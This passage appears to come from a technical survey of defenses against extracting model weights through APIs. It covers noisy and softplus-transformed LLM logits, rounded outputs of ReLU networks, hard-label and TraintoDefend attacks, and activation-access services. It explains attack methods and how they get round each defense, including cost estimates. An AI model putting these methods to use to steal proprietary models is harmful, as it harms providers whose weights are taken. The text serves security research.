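In the toy example with singular values 6.71, 5.48 and 0, an error of 0.01 in one logit raised the third value to 0.007. The norm of that error is 0.01, so by Weyl's inequality the third value could not exceed 0.01. To make the second and third values equal, the noise would need a norm of at least 2.74, which is half of 5.48.

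For a real model, the norm of the noise depends on the size of the matrix. If the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation *s*, the norm for *n* prompts and *v* tokens is about

s · (√n + √v)

which is the edge that *ScreeNOT* (2020) gives in scaled form. Boyle and colleagues used 10,000 prompts and Mistral's 32,000 tokens, so the norm is about 279*s*. With *s* = 1, Weyl's inequality guarantees a visible drop only if the smallest true singular value is above 558.

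The drop can survive much more noise than this, because the inequality covers the worst possible noise and random noise is rarely the worst. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that a true direction stands out from random noise once its singular value passes a threshold. For Gaussian noise the threshold is *s* times the fourth root of *n* · *v*, or about 134*s* here, a quarter of what Weyl's inequality requires. Chevreuil and Loubaton (2018), in *On the detection of low rank matrices in the high-dimensional regime*, proved for square matrices that no test can reliably detect a signal below the threshold. Such theorems assume that the signal has only a few directions. Mistral has 4,096 of a possible 10,000, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

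Boyle and colleagues found that moderate noise stopped the basic attack. For each prompt, they added the same amount to the logits of a random half of the tokens. When they added 0.1, the singular values still dropped sharply at position 4,096. At 0.5, the curve only bent there, and at 1 or 2 they saw nothing unusual.

### Why fresh noise only raises the price

When an attacker averages *k* answers to each prompt, the standard deviation of fresh noise falls by a factor of the square root of *k*, and the number of queries rises by a factor of *k*. A provider that doubles the noise forces the attacker to send four times as many queries for the same accuracy, but also doubles the error in the logits that other users receive.

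Boyle and colleagues simulated this attack on a defense that added 2 to a random half of the logits, giving noise with a standard deviation of 1. The defense appeared to break down at around 40 repeats. After that many, the noise is as small as if the provider had added 0.32 instead of 2. This fits their other results, in which adding 0.1 left a sharp drop and adding 0.5 left a bend.

If noise made the attack 40 times as expensive, recovering ada's last layer would cost $160 instead of $4. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, recovering the hidden dimension would cost $8,000 instead of $200, and recovering the last layer would cost $80,000 instead of $2,000. These costs would deter a hobbyist but not a competing company. The figures assume that noise affects OpenAI's models as it does Mistral-7B.

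An attacker who knows how the noise works has a better option than averaging repeated answers. In this experiment, each logit was either correct or exactly 2 too high, so the lowest of several answers is correct unless the noise hit that token every time. After 20 repeats, the lowest answer would still be wrong for about one token in a million. Mistral has only 32,000 tokens, so the attacker would probably recover every logit exactly, with half as many queries as averaging needs. Adding fresh Gaussian noise to a quarter of the tokens on each query would be an even weaker defense, because any value that appears twice for the same token is almost certainly the true one.

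Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) reach a similar conclusion about independent noise in a theoretical framework they call model privacy. Suppose a provider answers queries with a linear function of *d* inputs. An attacker can recover the function exactly from *d* queries if there is no defense. If the provider adds independent noise to its answers, the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the squared error the attacker will accept, so cutting that error to a tenth takes ten times as many queries. For a linear classifier that answers only yes or no, they prove that randomly flipping fewer than half of the answers does not change the rate at which the attacker's error shrinks with more queries.

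Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise often harms users more than it protects the model. An attacker combines thousands of answers, so independent errors largely cancel, while an ordinary user who asks a question once gets the full error. Their theorems concern learning a function from its answers, not the rank attack, but noise fails against the rank attack for the same reason.

Noise hinders researchers less if they can afford to repeat their queries. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that detects unannounced changes to a model. The auditor sends the letter "x" ten times, averages the logprobs of the first token of the answer, and compares the averages with earlier ones. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. If a provider added fresh noise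 to each response, ten times as large as the natural variation in the logprobs, the auditor would need about a hundred times as many queries, which would cost $14 a year. Noise multiplies the costs of both auditor and attacker, but the auditor's cost is much lower to begin with.

### Offsets, scaling and sorted noise

A provider can prevent averaging by adding the same noise each time it receives the same prompt. Boyle and colleagues first examined three simple kinds of noise and found that none hides the dimension.

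The simplest form of noise is a fixed offset, which adds the same list of numbers to the logits of every prompt. An attacker can cancel the offset by subtracting one prompt's logits from all the others. Even without this subtraction, the offset adds at most one dimension to the thousands that the logits already span.

A fixed offset works much better against functional copying. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker who imitates a function by averaging nearby answers learns the offset along with the function, however many queries the attacker makes. Against this attacker, no defense that harms users equally can improve on the offset by more than a constant factor. A provider that chose its noise because of this result would get no protection from the rank attack.

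Boyle and colleagues also tried multiplying the logits by a random factor between 1 and 11. This made the model's output much worse but did not prevent the attack. If the factor is the same for every token in a prompt, as the caption to their plot suggests, the defense fails in the same way as the secret factors in the earlier toy example.

The most promising simple method was to sort the noise. The provider draws one Gaussian value per token, then adds the largest value to the highest logit, the second largest to the second highest, and so on. This preserves the ranking of the tokens.

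But sorting makes the noise itself reveal the model's hidden dimension. Boyle and colleagues recovered Mistral's from the singular values of the sorted noise alone, without the logits. This is probably because sorting removes most of the randomness. The largest of 32,000 standard Gaussian values is nearly always around 4, and the middle one is very close to 0, so a token's noise depends almost entirely on the rank of its logit. If the logits also roughly follow a bell curve, the sorted noise is close to a rescaled copy of them.

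### Noise fixed by a secret key

The noise must therefore be the same each time a prompt is repeated but unrelated between different prompts. Boyle and colleagues adapted a technique from watermarking, in which a provider slightly favors a secret selection of tokens so that it can later recognize text its model wrote. In the watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), the last few tokens of the text determine the selection.

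That choice would be fatal here. An attacker could end every prompt with the same few words, and every prompt would get the same noise. The noise would then be a fixed offset, which the attacker can subtract. Boyle and colleagues instead derive the noise from the activations that enter the last layer, which depend on the whole prompt:

1. The model processes the prompt and produces its final activations and logits.
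2. A pseudorandom function combines the activations with a secret key and produces a number, the seed. The same activations always give the same seed, but without the key the seeds look random.
3. A random number generator uses the seed to draw one noise value per token.
4. The provider adds the noise to the logits. The model chooses its next token from the altered logits, and the interface returns them.

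The noise can lower the model's performance because it affects the text as well as the scores. If the provider altered only the scores, an attacker who can set a logit bias could ignore them and work out the true logits from the tokens the model outputs, as in the searches used on interfaces that don't return logprobs.

Boyle and colleagues added noise to the logits of a random selection of tokens, which covered between 10 and 50 percent of the vocabulary and changed with every prompt. They tried constant noise, which adds the same amount, such as 1 or 2, to each selected logit, and Gaussian noise, which adds a different random value to each.

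### Adding a softplus step

Additive noise can change the order of the tokens, and this is the main reason it makes answers worse. To preserve the order, Boyle and colleagues first transform each logit *x* with the softplus function:

softplus(αx) = ln(1 + e^(αx))

where α is a random factor between 1 and 4 that changes with each prompt. Softplus leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones toward zero. It turns 5 into 5.007, 0 into 0.693 and −5 into 0.007. The factor α widens the gaps between the top tokens. If two logits are 8 and 7 and α is 3, they end up about 3 apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 seldom reverses them.

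Softplus alone does not hide the dimension, because the attacker can invert the function. If *y* is the transformed value, ln(e^y − 1) gives back αx, the original logit multiplied by α, and the singular values again drop at 4,096.

Adding constant noise after softplus helps only a little. When the provider adds 1 to some of the tokens, the attacker shifts each prompt's values to give every prompt the same average, replaces anything at or below zero with a tiny positive number, and then undoes the softplus. In one test with noise on half of the tokens, the attacker estimated a dimension of about 3,600, which was 12 percent too low. When the provider subtracts 1 instead, many values become negative, which softplus never produces. The attacker uses the most negative value to work out how much the provider subtracted, then adds that amount back to the values that are not positive.

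Gaussian noise added after softplus withstood every attack that Boyle and colleagues tried, because each altered token has a different error and the attacker cannot correct them all with one number. Undoing softplus also magnifies small errors. Softplus maps a logit of −5 to 0.007 and a logit of −6.9 to 0.001, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides any logit in this range.

### What the noise did to Mistral-7B

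Boyle and colleagues measured the effect on users in several ways. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, Llama 3 8B, predicted the text that Mistral wrote, so lower is better. Total variation distance is the share of probability that the noise moved to different tokens. KL divergence also measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The last column shows whether the noise hid the dimension from all the attacks they ran.

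| Change to the logits | Tokens with noise | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Total variation | KL divergence | Hid the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.78 | 3.40 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Add 1 | 25% | 54.61 | 3.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Add 2 | 10% | 49.52 | 4.47 | 0.27 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Add 2 | 50% | 49.28 | 4.49 | 0.34 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Add 3 | 10% | 44.75 | 6.43 | 0.47 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Add Gaussian noise | 25% | 55.28 | 3.58 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Yes |
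| Add Gaussian noise | 50% | 53.65 | 3.74 | 0.23 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Softplus only | 0% | 57.78 | 3.26 | 0.48 | 3.22 | No |
| Softplus, then add 1 | 25% | 56.67 | 3.35 | 0.50 | 3.25 | No |
| Softplus, then subtract 1 | 25% | 56.87 | 3.39 | 0.49 | 3.26 | No |
| Softplus, then Gaussian noise | 25% | 56.55 | 3.37 | 0.50 | 3.27 | Yes |

The mildest additive noise lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 points and the strongest by 13 points, which is 40 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. A provider would have no reason to use the stronger settings if the mild ones hide the dimension.

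Softplus with Gaussian noise lowered the score by only 1.2 points and slightly improved perplexity. By these measures, it is the best of the defenses that worked. But it moved half of the probability to different tokens, and its KL divergence was 27 times that of the same Gaussian noise without softplus.

Softplus raises the logit of every unlikely token to about zero, and there are tens of thousands of these tokens. Suppose one token has a logit of 10 and the other 31,999 have logits of −5. The model gives the top token a probability of 99 percent. After softplus with α = 1, the other tokens have logits of about 0.007, and the top token's probability falls to 41 percent. With α = 2, it would rise to 99.99 percent. The provider draws α at random for each prompt and does not reveal it, so a user who reads 41 percent can't tell what the model's own probability was.

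This barely changes the two quality scores, which depend mainly on the order of the top tokens. Boyle and colleagues generated the text for the perplexity test at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token. They did not report results for a temperature of 1, where the model would sample from the altered distribution. In the example with α = 1, it would write one of the 31,999 unlikely tokens more than half the time, so softplus preserves quality only for users who want the most likely answer.

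Additive noise also harmed a weaker model much more. Gaussian noise on the logits of a quarter of the tokens raised GPT-2's perplexity by 64 percent, from 19.3 to 31.6, compared with 5 percent for Mistral-7B. Adding 3 to the logits of a tenth of the tokens raised GPT-2's perplexity to 66.7. A setting that is harmless on one model may therefore harm another.

### Attacks that use more prompts

The "Yes" entries in the table are only as strong as the attacks used to test them. Boyle and colleagues tried to average out the keyed noise, but their attack failed, and it could hardly have succeeded. Repeating a prompt would have returned the same noise, so they used new prompts for each of 50 matrices, 500,000 prompts in all, and averaged the matrices. Each row of the result mixes 50 unrelated prompts. This shrinks the differences between prompts, which the attack needs, by the same factor as the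 noise, so the attacker gains nothing.

An attacker could make better use of the same 500,000 answers by stacking them in one matrix with 50 times as many rows. The smallest true singular value would then grow by a factor of at least the square root of 50, or about 7.1, while the threshold for standing out from the noise would grow only by the fourth root of 50, or about 2.7. The ratio of the singular value to the threshold would therefore rise by a factor of at least 2.7, and it would keep rising as the attacker added prompts. The secret key does not prevent this, because it makes the noise look independent from one prompt to the next, as the theorems on random noise assume.

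By this reasoning, using *k* times as many prompts improves the signal by a factor of at least the fourth root of *k*, compared with the square root of *k* for *k* repeats under fresh noise. An attacker would therefore need at most about 40², or 1,600, times as many prompts to match the 40 repeats that overcame fresh noise. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, finding the dimension would then cost up to $320,000 instead of $8,000. No experiment has confirmed this rough estimate, but it suggests that keyed additive noise also makes the attack more expensive without making it impossible.

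Stacking does not work directly on the softplus version, because the transformed logits no longer lie in a 4,096-dimensional space. But the version in the table adds noise to only a quarter of the tokens, and the attacker can undo softplus exactly for the rest. With 10,000 prompts, the attacker gets 240 million correct values. The last layer and the activations together have about 155 million unknowns, so these values would in principle be enough to determine the dimension.

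It is hard to tell which values are correct, although any negative value must contain noise. Boyle and colleagues did not report an attack of this kind and left further attacks on the softplus method to future work.

They tried robust PCA, a method designed for data in which a minority of the values are badly wrong, but it never succeeded where the basic attack failed. Their matrix was a hard case for the method. For a matrix of this size, the theorem behind robust PCA guarantees success only if the dimension is below roughly 93 times an unspecified constant, and Mistral's dimension is 4,096. In its inventors' experiments, the method worked when up to 10 percent of the values were wrong, while most of the defenses in the table alter 25 or 50 percent. An attacker with more prompts could at least make the matrix larger relative to the dimension.

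These tests concern only the hidden dimension. Boyle and colleagues did not measure how much of the last layer an attacker could still recover. Noise first hides those of the 4,096 directions with the smallest singular values, and the directions with the largest remain visible long after the drop in singular values has disappeared. An attacker who guessed the dimension, as Finlayson and colleagues did for gpt-3.5-turbo, could keep the visible directions as an approximate copy of part of the layer.

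### When the same prompt gives different activations

The keyed noise also works only if the model produces exactly the same activations every time it receives the same prompt. A pseudorandom function gives an unrelated seed if even the last digit of one activation changes, and such changes are routine on commercial systems. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprobs fluctuated around their averages. One cause is differences between machines, as Finlayson and colleagues suspected. Another is that a provider processes many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic.

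Fu, Qi and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that the fluctuations are significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. The results were similar for every model they tested.

On a system like this, noise seeded by the activations would often be new for each query, so the attacker could average it away, using *k* queries per prompt instead of up to *k*². Rounding the activations before computing the seed would not reliably help, because a few of the 4,096 activations will usually lie close to a rounding boundary.

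A provider could make the model's arithmetic fully repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems whose custom code gives bit-identical outputs however the provider groups the requests. The easier solution is to compute the seed from the full text of the prompt, which does not depend on the hardware. Boyle and colleagues mention this only as an option for providers who do not want the noise to depend on the model, but it is safer on systems with ordinary numerical fluctuations.

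## Rounded outputs from small neural networks

Attackers can recover every weight of some small networks by measuring how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Rounding the output hides these responses. In one student experiment, rounding stopped a well-known attack while changing the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. The students then got around the rounding by changing the input in larger steps. With rounding, the attack needs more queries and recovers the network less accurately, but it is unclear how coarse the rounding must be to stop an attacker who expects it. Even returning only the predicted class does not rule out recovery.

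### How kinks reveal the weights

The attack works on networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU to the sum. The network's output therefore changes at a constant rate until some neuron's sum crosses zero. The neuron then switches on or off, and the rate changes abruptly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these abrupt changes to recover whole networks.

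Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two neurons:

output = 2 · max(0, 3a − b − 1) + max(0, a + b + 5)

The attacker holds *b* at 2 and varies *a*. The output is 7 at a = 0 and 15 at a = 2. A straight line between these points would give 11 at a = 1, but the output there is 8, so there must be a kink. The slope is 1 near a = 0 and 7 near a = 2, and lines with these slopes through the two known points meet at a = 1. The attacker then measures the slope just before and just after the kink in several directions.

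| Direction of movement from (1, 2) | Slope before | Slope after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase a | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Increase b | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Increase both equally | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Only the first neuron switches at this point, so the second contributes equally to both slopes and cancels when they are subtracted. The slope changes by 6 in one direction and 2 in the other, so the sizes of the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. If the weights had the same sign, moving in both directions at once would change the slope by 8. It changes by 4, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to 3 and −1. Since the neuron's sum is zero at (1, 2), its bias must be −1 on the same scale.

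The scale doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving its effect on the output leaves the network's behavior unchanged. But the attacker still has to find out on which side of the kink the neuron is active. In the general case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov tried every combination of signs in a layer, which takes computation exponential in the layer's width. Later attacks use faster methods.

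Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its activations for any input and repeat the procedure on the next layer. Small errors grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov solved this by finding more kinks for each neuron and using them to refine their estimate of its weights.

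| Neurons per layer, from input to output | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 · 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 · 10⁻¹² |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 · 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 1 · 10⁻⁹ |

The attack on the largest network, which recognizes handwritten digits, took less than an hour. These results depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any input, and sees the raw output of a network that calculates in 64-bit arithmetic. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov did not test defenses, but wrote that adding noise or returning only the predicted label would easily break the attack as they presented it.

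### What rounding hides

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested rounding for a course project at MIT. They knew of no earlier study of output rounding against this attack. The network calculates its output at full precision, and the interface rounds it to the nearest multiple of

s = 2^(1 − N)

where *N* is the number of bits. With N = 32, the step *s* is about 5 · 10⁻¹⁰.

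In the toy network, increasing *a* from 1 by 10⁻¹¹ raises the output from 8 to 8.00000000007. The interface rounds this to 8, so the slope appears to be zero.

Noman and colleagues ran the original attack program on three small architectures, with three randomly initialized networks of each. It succeeded on eight of the nine networks at 64 bits, where rounding has practically no effect, and on none at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. At 32 bits, the average error in the output was about 10⁻¹⁰ of the output's average size.

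A user could easily detect so small a change, contrary to the paper's claim, because 64-bit numbers can differ by as little as about 10⁻¹⁶, but few users would care. Many networks run in 32-bit arithmetic or less, and neighboring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, some 250 times coarser than the rounding. Running a network this way probably already protects a provider from the original program as much as this defense would.

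The reason the program failed is less clear. Noman and colleagues explain that it relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, which the rounding erases. But they also say that its test for kinks has a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and that its signal near a kink is around 10⁻⁶. Rounding to multiples of 5 · 10⁻¹⁰ would not erase differences of either size. The experiment shows that the existing program fails at 32 bits, but not which step fails.

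### Larger steps in the input

The attacker can recover the slope by taking larger steps, as Hasan and Vassilev did. If *a* increases by 0.1 instead of 10⁻¹¹, the toy network's output rises from 8 to 8.7, and rounding at 32 bits changes the measured slope by at most 5 · 10⁻⁹. Noman and colleagues built their new attack on this idea. To measure a slope at a point *x*, they query at a distance *R* on either side:

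slope ≈ (rounded output at x + R − rounded output at x − R) / 2R

Rounding can change the result by at most s/2R, so the error shrinks as *R* grows. But if the interval includes a kink, the formula mixes two slopes. The attack handles this as follows:

1. Start with a small *R* and multiply it by four until the output changes by at least 64 rounding steps. The error in the slope is then at most about 1.5 percent.
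2. Query the midpoint to check that the output still follows a straight line. If it doesn't, halve *R*.
3. If no straight stretch is long enough for 64 steps, use the longest one available, but reject the point if it covers fewer than four.
4. Measure the slopes in every input direction at many points along random lines. When the slopes differ between neighboring points, record the difference as a possible set of weights for one neuron.
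5. Collect about 200 of these differences, group those that point in nearly the same direction, and take the median of each group.
6. Work out the neurons' signs and biases, and fit the last layer to the observed outputs.

Tests of the new attack used two architectures, each with one hidden layer. In the table, the errors for 24, 20 and 18 bits were calculated in proportion to the rounding step, and the others were measured.

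| Bits | Rounding step | Average relative error in output | Original attack | New attack, 20-10-1 | New attack, 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 · 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 24 | 1 · 10⁻⁷ | 2 · 10⁻⁸ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | 2 · 10⁻⁶ | 3 · 10⁻⁷ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | 8 · 10⁻⁶ | 1 · 10⁻⁶ | not tested | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 3 · 10⁻⁵ | 5 · 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
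| 8 | 0.008 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.125 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On these figures, a provider would have to round to 16 bits or fewer and accept an error of at least 5 · 10⁻⁶, about 50,000 times the error at 32 bits. An error of five parts in a million would still make no difference to most research. A researcher who estimates a network's sensitivity from tiny input changes would have the same problem that the original attack had, and could often solve it in the same way.

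Noman and colleagues set a lenient standard for the new attack, counting it as successful if the recovered network's outputs differed from the true ones by less than half of their average size. At 32 bits, the best results had an error of about 10⁻⁴, but at 20 bits the error was closer to 0.1. Because they compared the networks' outputs rather than their weights, the results are weaker evidence of parameter recovery than those of the 2020 attack.

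Rounding also increased the number of queries the attack needed. On a network with about 3,300 parameters, the new attack used 7.7 million queries with 32-bit outputs and left an error of 12 percent. The original attack had recovered a slightly larger network almost perfectly from about 370,000 unrounded outputs, a twentieth as many. With 16-bit outputs, the new attack used 31.5 million queries and still failed, with an error of 68 percent.

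### How coarse the rounding must be

The paper gives two values for the safe setting, 18 bits in its abstract and 16 in its discussion. The table supports neither as a firm boundary, since the attack succeeded on five of six networks at 18 bits and on one of six at 16.

The networks are a weak basis for a general threshold, because none had more than a few thousand parameters and Noman and colleagues had trained them only briefly on random data. They varied the attack's settings on one network and found errors between 2 and 30 percent at 18 bits, but never below 60 percent at 16 bits. Changing those settings would therefore not have made the attack work at 16 bits, but a different attack might do better.

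The paper's test on a deeper network contradicts the threshold. On a single network with two hidden layers, the attack left an error of about 12 percent at both 32 and 16 bits and 11 percent at 8 bits, and failed only at 4 bits. The error hardly changed between 32 and 8 bits, although the rounding became about 17 million times coarser, so it probably came from another part of the attack. If the result holds up, the 8-bit rounding that the paper recommends is not safe either.

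Noman and colleagues attribute the failure at 16 bits to kinks that are too close together for the output to cross enough rounding steps between them. This is doubtful, because crossing 64 steps at 16 bits requires the output to change by only 0.002. The reported errors imply an average output of about 1.5, so the change needed is about 0.1 percent, and most straight stretches in a network with only ten hidden neurons should be long enough for that. The explanation is more plausible at 8 bits, where 64 steps amount to a third of the average output.

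An attacker could also find the slope from just two steps. Suppose the toy network's interface rounds to whole numbers. With *b* at 2 and *a* above 1, the true output is 1 + 7*a*. The interface switches from 8 to 9 when the true output passes 8.5, at *a* = 1.0714, and from 9 to 10 when it passes 9.5, at *a* = 1.2143. Between these two points, the true output rises by exactly 1 while *a* rises by 0.1429, so the slope is 7.

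The attacker can locate each switch, where the rounded output changes value, by repeatedly halving an interval. About 30 queries locate it to nine decimal places. Measuring a slope this way takes about 60 queries instead of two, but the attacker needs only two switches between kinks rather than 64 rounding steps. At 8 bits, a change of about 1 percent in the output is enough to produce two switches. Noman and colleagues note that the switches mark exact values of the output, but their attack doesn't locate them. If this method works on real networks, rounding multiplies the number of queries by about 30, unless it is so coarse that the output rarely switches twice between kinks.

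A provider could obscure the exact points where the rounded output changes by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on where the true value lies between the two nearest rounded values. As with fresh noise on logits, the attacker can average repeated answers. A hundred repeats would typically locate the true value to within a twentieth of a rounding step.

### Older attacks on linear models

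Attacks on simpler models show the same weakness in rounded confidence scores. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov write that in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found a way to recover fully linear models. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability *p*. The attacker can recover the sum by computing ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and then find the weights by solving a set of linear equations.

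If the provider rounds probabilities to two decimals, an attacker can choose two inputs with probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.88, because no kinks limit the size of the input change. Converting these probabilities back gives sums of about −2 and 2, each with an error of up to 0.05, so the slope between them is accurate to about 2.5 percent. The attacker can't spread the inputs much further apart, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 round to exactly 0 or 1.

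### Rounding the weights

Rounding a network's weights protects them much less than rounding its outputs. The rounded network still has straight stretches and sharp kinks, so the attacker can recover the rounded weights, which are the ones the provider uses. In tests by Noman and colleagues, the original attack remained nearly perfect with weights rounded to 16 bits and failed only at 8 bits. They don't explain this failure, but it may occur because coarse rounding makes many weights zero or identical, which the attack program may not handle.

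Rounding the weights of LLaMA 7B to 8 or even 4 bits did not affect the rank attack. This rounding might help an attacker find the unknown matrix that the rank attack leaves in its copy of the last layer. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that if the provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, only one of the infinitely many possible matrices should produce weights that all fall on the permitted values. Finding that matrix is computationally hard in general, though some cases may be easier.

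The kink attacks don't transfer to commercial language models, with or without rounding. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons. These models accept tokens, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount. They also use activation functions other than ReLU, contain components such as attention that the attacks can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network recovered this way. Finally, their interfaces return outputs of limited precision, which is the only one of these obstacles that the larger steps of Noman and colleagues address.

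### Returning only the predicted class

The most extreme form of rounding leaves only the predicted class, such as "dog" or "car", which researchers call the hard-label setting. The output then changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary between two classes. An attacker can still find points on this boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between an input labeled "dog" and one labeled "car".

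In a ReLU network, the decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where a neuron switches on or off. If the network has one hidden layer, an attacker can use these bends to learn about its weights. The attacker measures the direction perpendicular to each flat piece by finding nearby points on the boundary. The perpendiculars on the two sides of a bend span a plane that contains the weight vector of the neuron that switches there. Another bend caused by the same neuron gives a second plane, and the line where the two planes intersect gives the direction of the neuron's weights, up to sign.

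Hiding everything but the label means that recovering each neuron takes about thirty times as many queries, by a rough count that leaves out the search for suitable bends. With 784 inputs and 30 queries to locate each boundary point, measuring one perpendicular takes about 23,500 queries. Two bends require four perpendiculars, or about 94,000 queries per neuron. With precise outputs, four queries in each input direction near a kink are enough, or about 3,100 in total.

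Recovering 100,480 weights to 25 bits of precision each requires about 2.5 million bits of information if the weights are unrelated to each other. An answer with two possible labels carries at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least 2.5 million queries. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 3 million precise outputs on a network of that size, so this minimum alone does not show that returning only labels is a strong defense.

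The first hard-label attack of this kind, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), worked only on two-class classifiers and networks with up to four neurons, according to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). The later paper presents an attack whose query count and computing time grow as a fixed power of the network's size, which is far slower than exponential growth but can still mean a very large number of queries.

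Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute that the growth is always this slow. Some neurons are active for almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees them switch, and observing the switch becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it leaves a substantial error. Ito and colleagues recover the missing weights from how the neuron interacts with later layers, without waiting for it to switch.

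Researchers have continued to extend these attacks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) concerns finding each neuron's sign. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Hiding the scores deprives researchers of every measure of the network's confidence, while an attacker who can make enough queries may still recover the weights of a small network.

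### Training neurons to resemble each other

Kurian and Aysu, at North Carolina State University, proposed a defense in 2025 that leaves the interface unchanged. Their method, TraintoDefend, trains the network so that selected pairs of neurons have similar weights. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

penalty = λ · (sum of squared differences between the paired neurons' weights)

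A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but may lower the network's accuracy. Similar neurons should switch at nearly the same inputs, so an attacker would measure a mixture of their weights. Existing attacks failed to recover the protected networks within 48 hours. Users would still receive precise outputs, so researchers would keep the detail that rounding removes.

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the defense worked for a different reason. Two neurons with similar weights can still have kinks in different places, and a small enough step crosses only one of them. The researchers checked this on six protected networks, taking 116,000 to 302,000 measurements per network at each step size. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no measurement crossed more than one first-layer kink. With steps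 of 0.0001, 15 measurements did, all in the same network.

The attack failed later, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. For networks with 784 inputs, the original program assigns two measurements to the same neuron if as few as ten of their rescaled weights agree. Similar neurons easily pass this test, and a single false match merges two groups. In a protected network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, the program made about 50,000 false matches, involving all 64 first-layer neurons. It made none in unprotected networks of the same size.

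Wu and colleagues replaced the rule with one that compares all the available weights. It finds the factor that best scales one measurement to match the other, then checks how much the weights still differ and whether the same factor also matches the biases. Recovery of the first layer's weights and biases, up to scale and sign, rose from 0 to 100 percent on all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2 · 10⁻⁷. The new rule only changes how the attacker sorts measurements, so switching to it requires no extra queries. Wu and colleagues did not go on to recover the signs or the later layers, but the defense was meant to protect the first layer.

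TraintoDefend might work better combined with rounding, which Wu and colleagues excluded from their tests. Rounding forces the attacker to take larger steps, which are more likely to cross several kinks. When Wu and colleagues increased the step to 0.001, some measurements in every network crossed more than one kink, but never more than 3.4 percent of them. An attacker could discard so few bad measurements fairly easily, so the combination would help only if the rounding forced much larger steps.

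## Rounded or noisy activations

Some services let users read the vectors that a model computes internally. If users can see both the input and the output of a linear layer, they can calculate its weights, even from rounded or noisy values, because the errors average out over many inputs. Services that return a single vector for each text or image do not expose any layer in this way, but attackers can use the vectors to train a good surrogate. Adding the same amount of noise for everyone often hinders ordinary users as much as attackers, and it does the most harm to research on how a model handles a single input.

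### What the services return

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open models such as Llama 3.1 405B for researchers who lack the hardware. Users can read the inputs, outputs and gradients of every model component and overwrite activations while the model runs. In one example, setting three activations in an inner layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 reverses the meaning of its answer to the prompt "The truth is the".

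The service returns whichever values the user asks for, normally at the precision of the model's arithmetic. Many large models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart.

NDIF's models are public, so it has no secret weights to protect. A company could offer the same kind of access to let outsiders study a closed model, but it would then have to consider what the activations reveal about the weights.

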